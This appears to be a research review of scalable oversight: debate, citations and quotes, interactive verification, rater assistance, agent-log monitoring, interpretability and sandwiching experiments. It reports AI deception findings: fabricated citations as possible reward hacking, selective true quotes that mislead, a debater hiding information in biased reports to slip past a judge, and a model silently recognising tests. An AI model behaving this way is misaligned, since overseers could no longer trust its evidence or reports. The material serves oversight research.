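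An example from Irving and colleagues shows how debate should help a judge in theory. Alice claims to know how many primes there are below 1,048,576, which is 2²⁰. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test a million. Alice must say how many of the primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. She then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits they are arguing about one number, which the judge tests. The judge had access to everything throughout, and Bob's objections reduced a task that was far too long for the judge to a single easy step.

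In complexity theory, a judge with limited computing time who checks one model's answer can handle problems in the class NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is thought to be much larger. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the self-play study describes a known weakness in which a dishonest debater builds an argument so long and complicated that the honest one can't find a short rebuttal.

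There are two good arguments for hiding the passage from the judge. First, some of the evidence that supervisors need is out of reach. Irving and colleagues mention a ten-gigapixel image of the sky and the entire internet, and Michael and colleagues point to the training data of language models, which no supervisor could read. A supervisor then has to rely on extracts that somebody else has chosen, much like a judge who can't see the passage. Second, the design is easy to control. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so almost everything the judge knew by the end had come from the debate. It's much harder to find questions on which a judge has all the evidence but lacks the skill to use it and starts with no idea of the answer.

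These replies justify the experiments as tests of an information asymmetry, but they don't show that the results carry over to a capability gap. Showing that requires experiments in which the judge has the evidence.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), judges saw the whole of a programming problem or visual logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its solution. In debate, another copy of the stronger model also acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why.

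Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. Macro-F1 here averages how well the judge recognised correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the gain came from rejecting more wrong solutions, which lowered the false positive rate by 7 to 10 points. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critics were no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges stopped checking for themselves. Without a critic, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20B, had worked through the problem in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%.

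Argument can help a judge who has all the evidence, if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so they can't tell which condition matters more. They also found that all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Where debate worked, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so using the critic's verdict directly would have been about as accurate. The reason to keep a judge is that a critic might be dishonest, but the critics in this experiment were free to say what they believed, and none were trying to mislead.

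The largest recent study with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026. By design, it used no hidden passages. Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Across five experiments, 507 people each chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again.

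Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The difference is less impressive than it sounds because the debate group started lower. People chose between two statements, so if debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Guessing could therefore account for slightly more than half of the gain. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing couldn't have improved its accuracy in the same way. Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, weighted by their confidence, gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

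The AI judges had mixed results, which the paper's title simplifies. When they weren't told to hold a particular belief beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at about 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. These judges started with far more knowledge of the topics than the people did. A judge who is already right 90% of the time has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to be talked out of, so it is risky to conclude that people are better at judging debates.

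The human judges also knew less than Claude, even without a hidden passage. Claude had learned about mirror life in training, and most of the participants presumably knew nothing about it. They may have improved because the debates told them facts they lacked, as the quotes did for the judges of QuALITY debates, but these participants had no way to verify the facts. To test this explanation, another group could read a short, neutral summary of the same facts without any arguments. If that group did as well as the people who read the debates, the facts would explain the improvement. If it did worse, the arguments must have helped too.

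## Quotes, citations and records as substitutes for direct access

Evaluators often can't review all the evidence behind an answer, even when they have access to it. A research agent may read a hundred web pages to write a two-page report, and a coding agent may run thousands of commands. In practice, the evaluator receives a selection, such as a few quotes, a list of links or a summary of what the agent did.

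The model picks a passage, software confirms that the passage exists, and the evaluator judges whether it supports the claim. Suppose someone asks whether a K2 heater is safe to leave on overnight. The manual reads, "The heater may be left on overnight. This does not apply to the K2, which has no tip-over switch." The model answers yes and quotes only the first sentence. The software finds an exact match in the manual, and the evaluator sees that the quote supports the answer. Both checks worked as intended, but the answer is still dangerous because the model left out the next sentence.

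The later steps also have weaknesses. Word-matching software can't detect that a manual is out of date, and checking only that a link opens establishes even less. A hurried evaluator may not notice that a quote refers to a different heater. Showing a few sentences on either side of each quote would expose the K2 error with little effort, but it would miss an exception printed forty pages later.

Developers began asking models for quotes to make answers easier for raters to check. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that could search the web, had to collect passages as it browsed so that raters could check its answers without repeating the research. Its developers worried that a more capable model would pick sources people find convincing over sources that represent the evidence fairly. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) produced quotes in a format that guaranteed they were word for word,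 much like the verified quotes in later debate experiments. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a sample of factual search questions and 67% of a sample of questions from a Reddit forum. When it could decline the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

### Citations that exist and citations that support

Most AI products now cite a page or a paper without quoting it, so the evaluator first has to check whether the source exists. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked up more than 40,000 citations in public databases, but the results agreed with a person's labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. A missing entry could mean that the work doesn't exist or that the databases don't cover it, so an AI judge with web search had to recheck the doubtful cases.

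Naboulsi published the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model. Twelve open models then answered 900 questions from memory. The questions covered US federal case law, science and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. The models came from three families. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and models from three later stages of training.

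With no further instruction, the post-trained models fabricated at least one citation in about 34% of their answers. The rate rose to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations. The extra room for citations in longer answers doesn't fully explain this increase, because a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources produced a rate about 28 points lower. In the base models, asking for citations cut the rate from 9% to 1%, partly because these models seldom cite anything. But in Qwen2.5-72B, a base model added later, the rate rose from 48% to 72%.

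A rater who counts citations without opening them would reward this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model on surface features of citations, and it ranked the post-trained answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs, largely because the post-trained answer cited more. But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, and it didn't. On whether this is reward hacking, Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", since models may simply be following the instruction to cite something. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training.

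The timing of the increase also suggests that reward is not the main cause. The odds of a fabricated citation were already 10 times higher than in the base models after supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward, and 17 times higher at both later stages. This fits Schulman's account of how models learn to guess from example answers. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the best current systems.

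A citation may point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. The researchers then fetched every cited page, and an AI judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the specific claim. The table shows the results for five of the models, in per cent.

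| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages would be reassured, because nearly all the links open and most of the pages are about the right subject. But when the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, allowing more research, the share of claims supported by the cited pages fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when they read too many.

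The absolute figures are probably too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it. If the link supported only the last of three sentences, the other two could count as failures. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it also scored the claim as unsupported. The paper describes 130 queries, but success rates such as 83.3% and 93.3% are impossible with 130 and fit 30 per model, so small differences between models mean little.

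Other measurements vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where the cited page supported the claim for 78% to 94% of citations, depending on the system, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The benchmarks use different questions and score citations differently, so no single figure describes the accuracy of AI citations. None of them covers the K2 problem, because a page can support a sentence and still contain, further down, the reason not to believe it.

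### True evidence that misleads

People can mislead each other using only true statements, which psychologists call "paltering". *JANUS* (2026), a study of how language models distort facts, draws on research into this behavior. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), an economics paper, examines the same problem in a model of a trial where the jury treats whatever evidence it receives as a random sample. Suppose a ladder passed six safety tests and failed four. If only the manufacturer presents evidence, the jury sees six passes out of six. If the injured customer's lawyer presents the four failures, the jury sees all ten results and can decide as if it had full information, even though it still treats the evidence as a random sample.

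A jury that hears only one side could protect itself by assuming that missing evidence is unfavorable, but only if it knows that evidence is missing. If it knows that the manufacturer ran ten tests and sees six, it can assume the other four went badly. An evaluator who receives three quotes from an agent that read a hundred pages rarely knows what else was on those pages.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) argues that an opponent doesn't solve the whole problem, because even a debater who wins honestly can choose which true claims to make, how to frame them and what order to put them in. Holland and colleagues give the debater two objectives, where Φ is its success at the stated task and Ψ is some other effect it wants the debate to have. The debater picks the strategy with the highest expected value of Φ + λΨ among those whose expected Φ stays above an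 acceptable level γ, where λ is the weight it gives to Ψ. A judge who reaches the right verdict every time may still have no control over Ψ.

The worked case is a formal debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge rules against a report only if it misses the truth by more than a set tolerance, so the debater can bias its reports slightly in one direction without losing. Suppose honest reports scatter by 5 percentage points, and the debater shifts each one by 1 point in the same direction to hint at the answer to some unrelated question. No single report looks suspicious, but over 400 reports the scatter in the average shrinks to 0.25 points (5/√400), and the 1-point shift is easy to detect.

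Holland and colleagues prove that the information passed on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to look for persistent leanings over many rounds, which gives the judge more work and limits the debater's freedom without removing it. These mathematical results concern what a debater could do, and they don't establish whether current models do anything similar.

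### Letting the evaluator choose the checks

Another approach lets the evaluator, rather than the model, choose what to check. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a much weaker verifier asks questions chosen so that a false claim is likely to fail. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adapts this to a person checking a language model, with the model supplying the details for each check. The person accepts the claim once enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or the rounds run out first.

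In their example, a model's output states that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule breaks 10 of its 50 requirements, each random check has a 20% chance of exposing it, and the chance of accepting it after 14 checks is 4.4% (0.8¹⁴). If it breaks only one requirement, the organiser would need 149 random checks to bring that chance below 5%, so it would be better to check all 50 in order. Random sampling saves time only when an error affects many of the items that could be checked.

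Extra checks help catch false claims, but each one also gives the human another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. If the organiser misreads 2% of checks, a perfect schedule will pass 14 checks only about 75% of the time (0.98¹⁴). Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both bounds.

Some problems are structured so that a single error is easy to find. To check that AB = C for matrices A, B and C, the verifier can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong C passes at most half the time, so it passes five such checks at most about 3% of the time. In an example with assumed levels of mental effort, five of these checks met the error targets, while multiplying the matrices directly with the same effort did not.

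The theory requires a known chance that a check will expose a false claim, whatever the model answers. A heater manual doesn't meet this condition, because a page picked at random will almost never be the one with the exception. Zhang and colleagues also ran only simulations, with language models in both roles and no human participants. Accepted answers were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

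### What to show a rater

A developer who employs raters has to decide how much of an AI assistant's work to show them. Google DeepMind tested ten options in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Raters recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence score. Each group of raters saw a different part of this output.

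The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. Its verdicts were right on 60.5% of them.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

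Showing raters search results and quotes was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, which rose from 69.3% to 73.3%. The figures in the table imply a starting point of about 67%. Showing the verdict alone had no clear harmful effect, but the verdict misled raters when it came with reasoning or a confidence score, much as written explanations had misled crowdworkers in earlier fact-checking experiments. Raters who saw two opposing sets of reasoning did no better or worse than those with no help, and may have ignored both.

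The best arrangement used the AI fact-checker's verdict wherever it was confident, and a majority vote of raters with search results and quotes for the other sentences. On the full set of 1,918 sentences, this was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance and 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

In a later round, search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence score now made raters less accurate than they were with no help. The same pool of raters had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. They had presumably learned to find for themselves what the assistant used to find for them.

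These experiments don't show that quotes are safe when the model choosing them is trained to win raters' approval. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the fact-checker's final verdict was right, but its quotes could be fair and useful even when its verdict was wrong. Nobody had trained the fact-checker to pick quotes that would persuade raters. Rewarding a model for their approval could teach it to cut the quote off at "may be left on overnight".

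In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a more leading kind of help on a wider range of questions by showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On questions where the model was unsure, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions.

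Splitting questions into smaller parts and having people answer the parts the model was unsure of raised accuracy by 25 points on QuALITY, though that figure comes from only about 30 questions. It did not raise accuracy on tests of spotting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the parts focused on what a conversation was about rather than on whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

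Relying on an AI verdict can be a sensible way to save effort. Suppose one verdict in ten is wrong, and each uncaught error causes a rater ten minutes of rework. Checking a verdict then saves one minute of rework on average, so it is worth doing only if it takes less than a minute. A rater could read a highlighted paragraph in that time, but could not search a manual for the relevant page. In general, checking is worthwhile when p × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, L is the time lost if it goes uncaught, and c is the time taken by a check that reliably finds it.

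Experiments support this account. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave the wrong exit. Across five experiments with 731 participants, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made those answers easier to check, and when they stood to earn more for being right. Zhang and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who argue that AI assistance improves decisions only when it makes the AI's recommendation easier to verify.

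A link that opens at the highlighted sentence makes it almost effortless to confirm that the sentence is there, but it doesn't make it any easier to find what the model left out. Raters who feel they have already checked may be less inclined to look further.

### Records of what an agent did

A log of everything an agent did avoids the problem of selection but is too long to read. In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed lists and summaries of an agent's steps missed errors and felt overwhelmed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews in which 17 developers said they mostly spot-check and rely on rules of thumb. It also cites evidence that a display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

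Better displays save time. With *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about an agent's work, compared with 145 seconds with an existing tool. But these questions told people what to look for, such as which files the agent had produced, and a reviewer looking for a mistake has no such question. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who sees a short list of code changes and passing tests but can't tell whether the riskiest decisions are on the screen.

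One way to shorten the record is to find the decisions that a person needs to confirm. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can do this. The researchers took real coding sessions in which a user had objected to something the agent did, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. For each session, they marked the decision and the smallest set of log entries someone would need to judge it. The monitor has to find the decision without seeing the user's complaint. If it succeeds, the reviewer can read a few entries instead of the whole log. If it misses the deletion, the reviewer won't see it either, because, like the person with the heater quote, they see only what another model selected.

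### Evidence inside the model

A log of actions doesn't show what a model worked out without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can pay off within about 18 months. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading its output reveals less about how it reached an answer.

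One of the tools translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. The first receives a list of numbers representing the internal state of the model under study and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain useful information.

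This checks the description only indirectly, because training doesn't explicitly reward it for being faithful. A description could in principle contain a false sentence that the second copy has learned to ignore, or carry information in its choice of words that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but hadn't said so.

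Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, because many techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. An evaluator who doubts a quote can open the manual and read the next sentence, but a list of activations has no readable original to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested their findings by changing the prompts and comparing the results with those of other interpretability methods.

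## Sandwiching experiments and the two gaps they can mix up

Quotes, logs and readings of a model's internal activity are useful only if they help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. To test whether they do, researchers need to know the right answers and keep them from the people being helped. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to do this with existing models. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people but worse than another. The weaker group tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the stronger group checks the result. Cotra called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups'.

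*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules in more detail. The non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end of each round, when they compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. The researchers can then improve the method and try again. They hope to find one that works the first time on a new task, because nobody will be able to check the work of a system that surpasses every expert.

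Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned from far more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only sound advice from such a model, without consulting a doctor or a medical textbook. They might, for example, ask the same question in many ways and accept only consistent answers.

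The ban on textbooks suits the long-term problem, since no textbook would cover something that only a superhuman system had worked out. But it also means that non-experts lack a doctor's reference books as well as their training. If the model's help improves the non-experts' answers, the experiment can't show whether that help made up for the missing training or the missing books.

### Five minutes with a story, or no books at all

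Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version of the experiment. Participants could chat with the model, a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, but could not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Ten people took part, five on each of two tasks. Each answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

One task used MMLU, a set of exam questions at school, university and professional level. Participants had no time limit but couldn't use books or web search, so they were limited mainly by what they already knew. For example, one question described a deed that restricted new building plots to at least two acres, and asked for the legal name of such a restriction. All the facts were on the screen, but someone who had never heard of a "negative covenant" would have had to guess.

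The other task used QuALITY and mainly limited how much participants could read. Like the model, they had access to the whole story, but they had only five minutes for each question. Bowman and colleagues estimate that reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, so at that pace participants could read between a sixth and a third of it. The questions require no specialist knowledge, so the time limit acted like an information asymmetry.

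| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tested | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from other sources | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both tasks, people working with the model beat its best score by about 10 points. The expert figures are less reliable than the others. The 93.5% comes from the untimed readers in the original QuALITY study, and the 90% is an estimate of how a committee of specialists would score on MMLU.

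These averages leave out one participant from each task. Without help, one got 84% of the MMLU questions right and the other got 89% of the QuALITY questions right, both well above the model. Bowman and colleagues think they were unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, respectively. With them included, the unaided averages would have been about 63% and 57%. Leaving them out makes sense in a design that needs people weaker than the model, but the second case also shows how little separated the QuALITY participants from experts, since someone who could read fast enough came close to the untimed readers without help.

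Participants used the model differently on the two tasks. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotes and then searched the story to check them. When the model only paraphrased, they could still search for any distinctive detail it mentioned, such as a radium gun. On MMLU, where they had no text to search, they asked for definitions, asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model's answers changed. Even with these checks, only 81% of the answers were right on the 84 MMLU questions where the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%.

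### Combining knowledge without catching mistakes

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these conversations in *Confirmation bias*. On MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that cross-examining the model did harm. But it fits the simple explanation that some of the improvement came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

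A rough calculation shows that the whole improvement on MMLU could have come from people accepting the model's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves, without anyone catching a mistake by the model. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, which equals 57.2% when k is about 43%. If they accept the model's direct answer instead of guessing, and it is right 57.2% of the time, they will score about 76% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572), close to the measured 75.4%. The match is partly luck, since people can't always tell which answers they know and the model is probably weaker on questions that people find hard.

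The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, below the measured 76.8%, so checking quotes against the story may have helped there. Recchia and colleagues also note that their explanation doesn't account for the QuALITY result.

Deferring to the model becomes less impressive as models improve. If a model were right 96% of the time, people who knew 43% of the answers could raise accuracy to only about 98%.

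Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions to which people could contribute little, covering contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each of 192 participants, without web access, answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on the questions beforehand and gave each participant three it had answered correctly and one it had answered incorrectly.

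Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. Half of them read the model's arguments for both options before talking to it. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

Participants chose correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those 72, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. A model that was wrong but consistent, or that deliberately hid what it knew, would give participants less useful information.

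In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let 106 hired freelancers research questions on the web. Each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of research per question. All of them saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, written by the same model. For a question about translating "I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, the list suggested looking up the two candidate verbs, one of which means "to scream".

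The freelancers who had the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people who did the research without AI help also scored 73%. Neither the model's answer nor its research suggestions gave people an overall advantage, and accepting GPT-4's answer every time would have been at least as accurate as spending 20 minutes checking it.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs. A wrong answer about contract law may contain several true statements about contracts, and a reader who confirms those may then trust the conclusion too.

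A better list might have helped more. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to guide a non-expert well. In the first wave, people with the list did slightly but significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and paid a bonus for correct answers. The group without AI help was too small to give a precise average, and its members' scores ranged from 50% to 90%.

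The 18-point difference between the two experiments can't be attributed to web access alone. People without access started at about 55%, and the ten who had only the web scored 73% on questions from the same four fields, but those ten were different people who spent far longer on each question.

### When the user has the missing information

The user can also have information that the model lacks. Someone who asks for "a recipe-sharing platform" may have a fairly clear idea of the website they want but not know how to turn it into requirements for a programmer. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, 2026) built a system that divides such a request into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user picks or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system updates the remaining questions as it learns the user's preferences, then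 writes a full specification.

The researchers scored each specification by the share of requirements in a target document that it met. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average score was 35.9% after ordinary conversation and 55.4% with the new system. The paper reports this 19.5-point gain as a relative improvement of 54%. Ordinary conversation was also a weak comparison, because Google's coding tool scored 46.4% from the opening request alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system scored 61.8%, only about two points more than Anthropic's coding tool did without asking the user anything.

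In most of the tests, the non-expert was another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, which had the complete target document and instructions to behave like a non-expert. An AI judge scored the results. Only one hired person used the system, on ten cases, and the researchers supplied that person's requirements too. The experiment is good evidence that simple questions can draw out requirements that already exist. It doesn't test whether a non-expert could recognise a bad specification, or answer the questions sensibly with only a vague idea of the website.

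Zhou and colleagues also trained the part of the system that asks the questions. When the only reward was a penalty for each "don't care" from the simulated user, the average score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the target document raised it to 55.9%. The simulated user's reactions therefore helped slightly without an expert's judgment.

### Web access without expertise

GPQA, a set of science questions by David Rein and colleagues, shows how little access can help someone who lacks the skill to use it. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% despite having web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either knew an answer or guessed, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. (The benchmark index LabIndex lists a separate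 expert score of 81.3% for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so the lower figures probably describe a broader set.)

The non-experts could open many of the same pages as a physicist or chemist. But someone who doesn't recognise the kind of problem may not know what to search for, or whether the equation they find applies. Rein and colleagues wrote the questions to be "Google-proof", so the result shows that such questions exist but not how common they are.

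AI models have since outscored the experts. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the Diamond questions. Sandwiching needs experts who are more reliable than the model, so an experiment on these questions would now have to use the answer key instead.

### Separating the gaps with four groups

To measure the two gaps separately, researchers need non-experts and experts to judge the same kind of answers both with and without the source. Suppose the task is to decide whether a model's claims about long technical reports are true. The results might look like this, using invented accuracies:

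| | Without the report | With the report | Gain from the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Experts | 60% | 92% | 32 points |
| Gain from expertise | 5 points | 17 points | |

Evidence and skill reinforce each other because experts understand more of the report than non-experts do, and the report gives experts something to apply their expertise to.

An experiment that compared only non-experts without the report and experts with it would find a gap of 37 points, but it couldn't separate the effect of the report from the effect of expertise. If the non-experts received the report first and were then trained to expert level, the report would seem to add 20 points and the training 17. If they were trained first, the training would seem to add 5 points and the report 32. The estimates differ by 12 points because having both the report and the training adds 12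 points beyond the sum of what each adds alone.

Real results may show the opposite pattern. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested AI models on trivia questions with and without a supporting passage. The passage raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 21% to 41%, but a much larger one's only from 59% to 65%, probably because the larger model had already learned many of the answers in training. (Another model, Llama-3-8B, fell from 67% to 43% with the passage, which suggests that it handled the longer prompt badly.) These models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but the same thing could happen with people, such as a lawyer who is given a copy of a statute she already knows by heart. Researchers who want to measure how well experts use evidence should therefore choose sources that the experts haven't already learned.

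Among studies of human raters, Jain and colleagues came closest to varying both factors, because they retested quotes from an AI fact-checker after their raters had more practice. However, all the raters could search the web, so the unaided group didn't lack evidence as the design requires. A few more hours of fact-checking also wouldn't have made them experts in the subjects of the claims.

A proper test would need many judgments. With 100 independent judgments in each of the four groups, the 12-point difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance, because its standard error would be about 9 points. With 500 in each group, the standard error would be about 4 points.

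The published experiments each cover only part of the design:

| Experiment | Who took part, and what they had | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Non-experts without reference works | Non-experts with textbooks or web search, and specialists with and without them |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Capable readers with the story for five minutes | Texts that require expertise, and both non-experts and experts with no text and with unlimited time to read it |
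| Recchia and colleagues, web research | Non-experts with web access | Non-experts given the same time without the web, and specialists with and without it |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly a simulated non-expert with the target document | Real beginners and experienced software designers, judging specifications with and without the target document |
| GPQA | Non-experts with web access, and experts | Non-experts without web access, and experts tested both with and without it |

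Filling the four cells would measure the gaps, but a sandwiching experiment also has to measure how the model's help changes them, so each group would judge a second set of claims with the model's assistance. If the model mainly finds relevant passages, as it did for the QuALITY participants, its help should matter less to people who have had time to read the source. If it also explains the material well, its help should improve non-experts' judgments even after they have read the whole report.

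### What a hidden passage can predict

Most people who judge QuALITY debates can understand the story once they have it. In the invented table, they correspond to the experts, whose accuracy rises from 60% to 92% when they get the report. An experiment that hides the story from such people can predict how much a supervisor would gain from seeing a missing log, document or camera view, if the supervisor could understand it.

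Someone supervising a system more capable than any person would be more like the non-experts. If evidence and skill reinforce each other, the hidden-passage result will overstate how much this supervisor gains from seeing everything the system sees. A method that works by passing evidence to the judge may also be much less useful when the judge already has the evidence but can't interpret it. Kenton and colleagues' debates with and without a hidden article suggest the same.

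Researchers could improve the prediction by testing several levels of skill. They might ask chemistry professors, graduate students and school pupils to judge claims about the same research papers, with and without access to the papers. If access added 30 points for the professors, 20 for the students and 5 for the pupils, sharing evidence would probably do little on its own for people supervising a system far more skilled than they are. A gain of 20 points at every level would give more reason to expect access to remain useful as the skill gap grows. Access could still stop helping beyond the range of human skill, as it does for the radiologists, who can see the X-ray but have no known way to tell a patient's race from it.
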